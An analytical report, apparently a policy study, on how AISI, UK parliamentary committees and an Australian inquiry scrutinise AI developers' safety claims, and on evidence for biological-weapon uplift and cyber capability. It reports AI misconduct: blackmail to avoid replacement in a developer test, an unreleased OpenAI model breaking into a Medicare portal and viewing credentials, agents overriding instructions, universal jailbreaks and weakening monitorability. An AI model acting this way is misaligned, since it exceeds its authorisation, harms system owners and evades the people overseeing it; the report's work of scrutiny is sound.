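The Trends Report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. AISI says it wants to show general trends rather than compare developers. That is sensible, and anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate, but anonymity also stops readers from comparing AISI's results with system cards. If a developer reported a low score for its model and AISI measured a high one, nobody outside AISI and the company could tell from this report.

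Leaving the systems unnamed also weakens one of the report's best-known findings. AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second, a fortyfold increase. AISI presents this as a sign of progress, and it may well be, but AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. In a separate comparison of two recent models from different companies, AISI found a tenfold difference in expert time. Some of the fortyfold increase could therefore reflect a difference between companies rather than an improvement over time.

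AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and the case for secrecy is stronger here. As a result, nobody outside AISI can judge whether the tasks are realistic or whether AISI marked them fairly.

Outsiders can check some of AISI's work because it has published papers and posts on several of its methods, as well as the software it uses to run tests. Its self-replication tests, which measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers, come from a published benchmark, though the main chart uses 11 of the 20 tests. AISI calls the tasks in its opening charts representative of its full collection, but readers can't check this for the private tasks.

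### From pooled results to named models

AISI chose to leave model names out of the Trends Report, but it had no general rule against naming models. With its American counterpart, it had already published evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 the following month. In November 2025 it wrote about its alignment tests of three more Claude models.

AISI named the models in its published results much more often in 2026. It published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and one of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. Because its September report named GPT-6 Astra, readers could compare the attacks AISI saw in its simulations with OpenAI's figure of zero, which came from different tests.

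In July 2026 AISI also published its own measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, which is longer than the four to eight months in the Trends Report for roughly the same period. Both ranges could be right, since they come from different tests. But the July figures are more useful to a government worried about hacking, and they suggest that the Trends Report's range made open models look somewhat closer to the leaders than they were.

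AISI has continued to publish reports that name the models it tests. Its cyber results of December 2026 name three OpenAI models, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists run times, costs and several caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off. The same week, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's own pre-deployment testing that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening. Governments can compare this finding with developers' accounts of their own monitoring.

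AISI promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but as of late November 2026, almost a year after the first, its posts included no second one. Its reports on single models only partly fill the gap. They use different tests and budgets, and AISI chooses which models to write about, so readers can't simply compare the scores to find a trend. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI plans to run its newest cyber test on other companies' models. If it publishes those results and names the developers, governments could compare several of them on one test that none of them wrote.

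## How do parliamentary inquiries use developers' reports?

Parliamentary committees question people in writing and in person but, unlike AISI, don't test AI models, so they learn about a developer's findings only if someone brings them up. In two UK inquiries and one Australian inquiry from 2025 and 2026, members learned a good deal about how companies had behaved, but much less about whether the companies' tests were sound.

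### How a committee gathers evidence

An inquiry usually begins with a public call for written evidence. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights took submissions on AI until 5 September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee then questions some people in public. A written submission can lead to an invitation to speak, as it did for the campaign group Privacy International, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

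Committees also write to companies directly. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the "Business Committee") wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It gave them a week to say whether they would attend a hearing and asked for written answers beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The letters contained ten questions, including some on compulsory safety tests and AISI's access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

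UK committees have formal powers to send for people and papers, but they normally start with an invitation. LBC uses both "summoned" and "invited" for the same letter. In practice, the head of a foreign company can often decline to attend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the Australian inquiry and sent his chief strategy officer instead.

A system card, or a finding from one, can enter this process in several ways. For example, a company may describe its own results or records in a letter. The Treasury Committee (2025) published replies from AI providers on 9 October 2025. According to a summary by Financial Institutions News, Google listed customer chatbots and money-laundering checks among the most common uses of AI it sees in finance. This is usage data, so it belongs to class 1.

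A witness may mention a system card from memory, or a committee member may quote a document in a question. For example, Sir Desmond Swayne, an MP on the human rights committee, quoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after reading only the introduction to the book, which he had been sent unsolicited.

Developers' findings also reach committees through other public assessments. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness complained on 29 October 2025 that the Government had announced no plans to deal with the risks in "their own International AI Safety Report". "Own" is misleading, because the government doesn't control the report's contents. A committee that takes a claim about a new model from the report may be getting a developer's finding at second or third hand.

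### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to 12 members from both Houses of Parliament, published its AI report on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The inquiry deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, and less with what the most capable models can do.

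The choice of witnesses reflected this. At the last oral session, on 25 February 2026, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights said the big companies it had heard from were Microsoft, Meta and Google. They had sent specialists in human rights, privacy and technology's effects on society. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the witness list for 2026. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that the questions to Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister that day ranged from misinformation and child safety to existential risk. That range probably left little time to discuss how any company had tested its models.

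Members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to the subject on 17 December 2025, when they questioned two American academics (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told them that existing systems had been tested and "shown to lie, to try to escape, or to blackmail". He said companies typically "staple that report" to the model and release it anyway. He didn't say which systems he meant, who had tested them or where the results were. Baroness Lawrence replied that this was "scary stuff", and the chair then asked for examples of good regulation.

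The remark about blackmail probably goes back to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Quartz, Anthropic's staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic found that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. That figure applies to one invented situation, in which Anthropic had supplied both a motive and a secret, and does not measure how often Claude blackmails its users.

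Yampolskiy may instead have had in mind a later Anthropic study of 16 models from several companies. Some models from Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also blackmailed fictional executives, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Anthropic's results on Claude are self-reports, but its results on GPT-4.1 are an outside test and so belong to a different source class, probably class 4, because anyone could buy access to that model.

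Yampolskiy's claim has a basis, and he was right that developers publish such results and then release the models. But the committee didn't hear that the best-known example was a fictional scenario written by the developer. It would have found this out by asking who tested the models.

The other academic was Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who studies AI and work. He told the committee that in 2022 leading forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI later won it. He didn't say who had marked their answers. He also described a study he and colleagues ran at a consulting company, which found AI unexpectedly good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others.

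The committee's final report cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The break-in happened almost five months after the last oral session, so members never questioned OpenAI about it in those hearings. The break-in itself is class 5 evidence, but whether the agents ignored or overrode instructions depends on what OpenAI had told them to do, and the evidence for that is in the company's own records.

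The table covers the main claims about what advanced AI can do or has done, taken from the December session and the two Mondaq summaries of the final report.

| Claim | Who made it | Source given | Source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have resorted to blackmail in tests | Yampolskiy | None | Probably 1; 4 for some other companies' models |
| Models have lied in tests | Yampolskiy | None | Unclear |
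| Models have tried to escape | Yampolskiy | None | Unclear |
| Two companies' models won Olympiad gold | Mollick | The companies' names | Depends on who marked the answers |
| AI is unexpectedly good at some work and bad at other work | Mollick | His own study | 5 |
| AI systems can ignore or override instructions | The committee | OpenAI's July 2026 incident | 5 for the break-in, 1 for the instructions |
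| Large language models behave in disturbing and unpredictable ways | The committee | Its witnesses | Depends on the witness's source |
| AI makes it easier to identify people in anonymised data | The committee | None in the summary | Unclear |

Few of these could support much on their own, but most of the committee's recommendations don't depend on them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, rests the case for a new law largely on gaps in existing ones. Whether or not Claude has ever blackmailed anyone, regulators can't test an AI system before its release or stop the release, and developers deal with AISI voluntarily.

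The committee includes developing very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, in its list of possible prohibitions and leaves the details to a public consultation. This proposal depends much more than the others on what AI can do. The case for it rests mainly on forecasts, which don't belong to any source class because nobody has measured what they describe. According to Privacy International, the Government's deadline for replying to the report has passed without any commitments.

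### The Business Committee questions the companies

On 8 July 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, welcomed three ministers to what he expected to be the "final panel" of its AI inquiry (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened within days. On 13 October the committee heard from the four AI companies, four former employees who had become whistleblowers, and senior officials.

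Infobae reports that Byrne told Wired he wanted to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic supported some binding rules, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to do so.

Everything the companies told MPs about their models was class 1. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. OpenAI had earlier said that the model fell short on staying within its authorization. Refusing harmful requests and staying within the limits of a permitted task are different abilities, so an MP who had both statements could have asked which of them the model had failed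 at, and by how much.

Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that the company thought its released models were safe, and that Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, had been finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws were serious and how many had been independently confirmed. He also warned that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, though he was describing a possibility rather than a test result.

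MPs did better when they asked what the companies would do. Both men said they would act if AISI or the security services gave them evidence that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Booth-Smith promised to withdraw the model. But both told MPs on the record that they don't fully control models running on other companies' systems, which limits this safeguard.

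AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee that the institute doesn't certify models and can't block the release of one it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which Infobae describes as AISI's parent department, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now. If AISI has tested a model, the company can therefore truthfully say so in its system card, but it can't say that AISI approved the model.

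The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November, identified ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Companies had told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee noted that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee called for a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to demand independent verification and to delay or prohibit a release.

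The committee also wanted new assessments whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or uses change materially. Even an honest and careful system card describes a model only at a particular moment, and new assessments would address that weakness.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

The Australian inquiry investigated a specific incident involving the government's own computers. In June 2026, while training and evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it ran commands, looked at internal files and login credentials,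 and saved files of its own.

The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach publicly later that month. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the joint select committee on AI in Sydney and apologised.

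Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and conceded that it should have given partial information sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

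Kwon agreed that the breach at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The inquiry therefore depended on OpenAI for the date of the breach, the model's task and what the model did once inside. The agency, which learned of the breach from the email, could confirm when the email arrived. At the time of the hearing, the government was still reviewing the breach and its own systems.

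The Medicare incident is therefore mostly class 1 evidence, even though it happened on someone else's computers. The Hugging Face case is stronger in this respect because the victim itself noticed and disclosed the attack.

The distinction is especially important for claims that something did not happen. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence that the model had seen medical records or individual patients' data. The Straits Times reported OpenAI as saying that no such data "were accessed", which is a stronger claim. That claim may well be true, but the model had looked at credentials, and an independent examination of the portal's own logs would be a much better reason to believe it than a statement from the company responsible.

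Anthropic's evidence had the same weakness. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. A large search is stronger evidence than a bare denial, and Orr at least works on the subject he was asked about. But OpenAI had missed the Medicare breach in its own records for weeks, and the committee could not repeat Anthropic's search.

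Kwon's evidence also showed how hard such a search is to check. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with its own AI models. A parliamentary committee could not repeat that review, but it could ask for a sample of the records, or ask the affected agencies to compare OpenAI's account with their own. Australia was also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

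### Do hearings test what developers report?

Supporters of hearings can point to several answers that the companies probably would not have volunteered, the best being Kwon's concession about the undiscovered breach. The writers of a system card decide which questions to answer, whereas in a hearing somebody else decides and everyone can see an evasive reply. Former employees also told the Business Committee about commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns, which a company is unlikely to describe in its own card.

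Nearly all these successes were about conduct, though. Members established who told whom, how late they did it, and what the law allows. None of the three inquiries offers a clear example of a member forcing a company to correct a test score or admit that a test was badly designed.

The obvious explanation is that members lack the expertise. Lord Alton, who chaired the December session of the human rights committee, said that many of its members struggled to keep up with progress in AI. Later in the session, Swayne asked both witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligent AI out of ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick said five. Such ratings tell a committee how worried an expert is, but give it nothing to check. Sceptical witnesses can be just as vague. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one told a Commons committee that the hype and marketing from AI companies was "so misleading",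 which gives members a reason to be suspicious in general but doesn't help them assess any particular figure.

Both UK committees questioned the companies' assurances by asking who could verify them, and found that nobody had the legal power to insist on verification. That finding is more useful than another summary of test scores, and reaching it took no technical training. The questions members missed weren't especially technical either. They could have asked who ran a test, on which version of the model, and whether AISI had seen the results.

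MPs can also learn from AISI's technical judgements, but only from the parts that reach them. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read passages from an AISI letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees. AISI had written that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is an accelerating development", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. It also believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Associated Press report that WSOC-TV published as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain".

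The passages Burnham read out don't identify the evidence. At least some of it probably came from companies, since they hold the records of how they build their own models. The committee chairs in the room could have asked AISI for the full letter and a list of its sources.

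## Which claims about biological and chemical weapons rest on developers' word?

Public assessments say that leading models needed stronger safeguards against misuse, that models outperform experts on biology and chemistry questions, and that models help novices. Almost all the published evidence that the safeguards were needed comes from developers. AISI and others have tested the other two claims themselves, although their results on novices look contradictory at first.

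### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025. The company's threshold at the time, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), covered models that can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic tested how close Opus 4 came to this threshold by measuring how much the model helped people with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, having specialists probe it, and setting it problems in virology and computational biology.

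According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some outside testers also told the company that the model "performed qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. That remark is the closest thing to an independent assessment in the document, but Anthropic doesn't say there which testers made it or what they had seen. The remark is class 2 evidence, and the rest is class 1.

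*Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the accompanying announcement, explains that Anthropic's policy requires stricter protections when a model has reached a threshold, and also when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. A model can therefore get stronger safeguards just because its tests were inconclusive or unfinished. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might later remove the extra protections.

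The International AI Safety Report says developers added safeguards after they could not rule out the danger. Public assessments leave out that Anthropic had decided soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stricter protections, whether or not it had shown by then that they were necessary. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them. The results for Opus 4 gave it a further reason, but the safeguards alone are weak evidence that the model was dangerous, because Anthropic had planned to apply them anyway.

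OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold for biology, but treated it as High anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the protections that go with that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the card for the model released the following month, repeats the reasoning almost word for word.

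Google DeepMind's early warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was more definite, but it is still a statement about the model's knowledge, made by the developer under its own framework.

Outside confirmation of these decisions is hard to find. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach "industry-leading" and praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. NTI was judging whether the decision was prudent, which an outsider can do from the system card alone, not reporting a test of the model. AISI's Trends Report can't confirm the decisions either, because it doesn't name the models.

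AISI has published more about the safeguards. It reports finding a "universal jailbreak" for every system it has tested, meaning a method that gets round the safeguards for many different harmful requests. Governments therefore have better independent evidence of how strong the safeguards are than of whether the models needed them.

The safeguards also covered less than readers might assume. The First Key Update's highlights describe measures against misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, but at launch the new filters that Anthropic ran on Opus 4's conversations covered only biological weapons. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic relied on the model's ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests.

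### From one threshold to two

Anthropic has since replaced CBRN-3 with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and deploy them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more expert users.

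| Model | Date | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Far enough below CBRN-3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out CBRN-3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 "likely crossed", in an outside summary |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not crossed, but a less clear judgement than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
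| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-2 not crossed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 |

The words "likely crossed" come from *Section 2*, another page by the same summariser, and may not be Anthropic's own. If they are, they make a stronger claim than "could not rule out". The later wording is weaker again. Anthropic says it treats both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 "as having" CB-1 capabilities, and it released Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5. A public assessment that said these models had "reached" a biological threshold would overstate the evidence, as it would for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI labelled "High" as a precaution.

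The most worrying statement is about experts. In the June 2026 card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the decision to place the model below CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. Bengio and colleagues note a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. Anthropic's statement suggests that experts deserve at least as much attention as novices, but it is class 1 evidence, and most independent studies have tested novices.

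Whether Mythos 5 stays below CB-2 also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By the time of the Claude Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, a model had to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new wording seems harder to meet, though Anthropic calls it a clarification and may have meant this all along. A model that significantly helps well-resourced actors can still fall short of replacing the world's leading specialists, but it would have come much closer to meeting the earlier threshold.

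*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach CB-2. The outside reviewers point out that the conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. To their knowledge, Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May, several months before the release. The reviewers could look for gaps in the argument, but they had only Anthropic's published material and couldn't rerun the evaluations.

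### Do models know more than experts?

The claim that models outperform experts on written questions has much better independent support. On AISI's private exams, described earlier, models scored about 40% below biology experts in 2022 and first overtook them in early 2024.

AISI also reports results for troubleshooting questions, which cover why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. Experts averaged 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts in biology, which works out at about 83%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested could do so.

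In another set of tests, AISI added photographs and wrote the questions as a beginner would ask them, for example about contamination or the reading on an instrument. These questions are closer to what a novice would need help with. Until 2025, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have. In mid-2025, they outscored the experts for the first time, on tasks where the experts had scored between 42% and 64%.

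These results are mostly class 3. The virology troubleshooting result for OpenAI's o3, mentioned earlier, is probably class 4, because anyone could use that model. Developers' own biology tests support the same conclusion. Several testers used different questions and got similar answers, so this claim would still be supported even if every developer's figures were wrong.

AISI also found that models could look up the right genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design without mistakes. A high score on separate questions doesn't guarantee that a model can combine the answers. The same weakness appeared later when novices relied on models in a laboratory.

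Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report this about evaluations in general, and the studies of novices discussed below are all about biology. For chemistry, governments have AISI's exams, which show that models are knowledgeable. They also have developers' judgements about what that knowledge makes possible. Extending the biological findings to "chemical and biological weapons" assumes that the two are alike.

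### Two answers about novices

Even if a model gives good answers, a government still needs to know whether a beginner can use them. The beginner has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes and carry out the work. Uplift studies test this, usually by comparing people who use the model with a group that has only the internet.

AISI asked people without scientific expertise to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task. AISI reports that those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In its other protocol tests, AISI scores the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing.

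*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, published by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, also reports a large effect. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

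*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much less dramatic result from a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that model the process of making a virus. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

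The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, came closest to significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

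Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. The AI group also got further into the work, with a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

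| Study | What novices did | Result compared with the internet alone | Source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one (2.8 to 7.9) | Mostly 3 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* | Solved problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | Probably 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | 1.42 times the chance of success on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | Probably 3 |

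The Hong trial is probably class 3 because the models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers, and ordinary users can't switch those off. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's consortium, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This matters because a finding of little uplift suits AI companies. Still, the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a funder had little room to influence the result.

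### Why both results can be right

Part of the gap between 4.7 and 1.42 arises because 4.7 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of success rates. AISI doesn't report the two groups' success rates. If half of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds were 1 to 1, and odds of 4.7 to 1 would mean that 82% of the AI group succeeded, or 1.6 times the internet group's rate. If only 10% of the internet group succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. The 1.6 figure is within the range Hong and colleagues found, and 3.4 is above it.

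The rest of the gap probably comes from what the participants had to do. AISI's novices produced a document, which language models are good at doing. In the laboratory, people also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, handle the equipment and keep cells alive for days. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

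The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. Hong and colleagues point out that expert-written test questions use technical terms and assume a reader who can judge the answer. AISI's photograph questions deal with the problem of technical terms but still assume a reader who can judge the answer.

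The trial could also have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Suppose that AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 54%, multiplying the odds by 4.7, and that one in ten people with a plan has the manual skill to finish. In a trial of this size, between one and two people would finish without AI and about four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

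The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference, but better evidence that it doesn't make a very large one, at least for these models and tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish. They overestimated both rates and expected AI to help much more than it did, which is a reason for governments to be careful with expert estimates of uplift as well as with test scores.

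### Checking the 2025 decisions against the trial

The Hong trial also comes closest to an outside check on the decisions of 2025. The available models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month before the trial began, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four-fifths studied science or a technical subject, so they closely resemble the people described in Anthropic's threshold.

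The trial suggests that models gave people like these modest help with laboratory work. That doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI was wrong to add safeguards, since neither had claimed that its model would turn novices into weapon makers. It is also unclear how much help would count as "significant". A 1.4-fold increase in success could matter a great deal or very little, depending on how many people were trying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the topics that still need more work.

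The trial also can't show whether Anthropic's uplift study, which the International AI Safety Report cites as evidence of "substantial" help, reached the right result. Anthropic studied tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, whereas Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not study acquisition. Anthropic's result is plausible because it fits the large effects that others have found on written tasks. But Bengio and colleagues say larger studies are needed to confirm findings of this kind, and no outside group seems to have repeated Anthropic's study.

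AISI also has some laboratory evidence. It says novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Trends Report gives no figures for a comparison group, which makes the novices' success hard to interpret, since more than half of Hong's internet group managed to grow cells without AI. Hong and colleagues also found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at that task. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this work, which would be valuable because the only other recent public study of this kind seems to be *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small to settle whether AI helps novices with lab work.

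All the models in the Hong trial date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models are better at biology, and people are getting more used to working with them. The researchers warn against reading their result as a worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so any claim about how much they help novices in a laboratory is either an extrapolation from older results or a developer's judgement.

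### The step nobody has measured

No public study has measured whether AI makes people more likely to complete the whole process of making a weapon. The Hong trial came closest, but its participants did the tasks separately, and some tasks were simplified. They didn't have to obtain controlled materials or set up a laboratory in secret. The virus they worked with is also easier to make than influenza and can't reproduce by itself, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, which ran the trial.

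The legal and security obstacles described earlier explain much of this gap. Bengio and colleagues add that much of the relevant data is classified, so some governments may know more than they can publish.

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested", and that is still true of the evidence on this last step. Researchers could legally narrow this gap in the evidence by having novices carry a harmless project from the first order of materials to the finished product, with current models, more participants and more time. Until someone does, governments have to rely on exam scores, written plans, one inconclusive laboratory trial and what developers say about their own models to estimate how far AI has raised the chance of an attack.

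## Which claims about cyber attacks have been measured independently?

Outsiders have probably tested AI models' hacking skills more thoroughly than any other dangerous ability. AISI has published how often named models complete a whole simulated attack, and the security company Irregular has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices. Their results support developers' claims that models are improving fast, but don't establish whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold. AISI's best-known results also come from undefended networks.

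### Why hacking is easier to test than biology

In most of AISI's cyber tasks, the model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. It succeeds if it returns the right sequence, so no specialist has to judge its answer. Testers can also let the model carry out the harmful act itself, because a skilled team can build a vulnerable network for it to attack. The equivalent test for biological weapons would mean asking novices to build one, which nobody can responsibly do.

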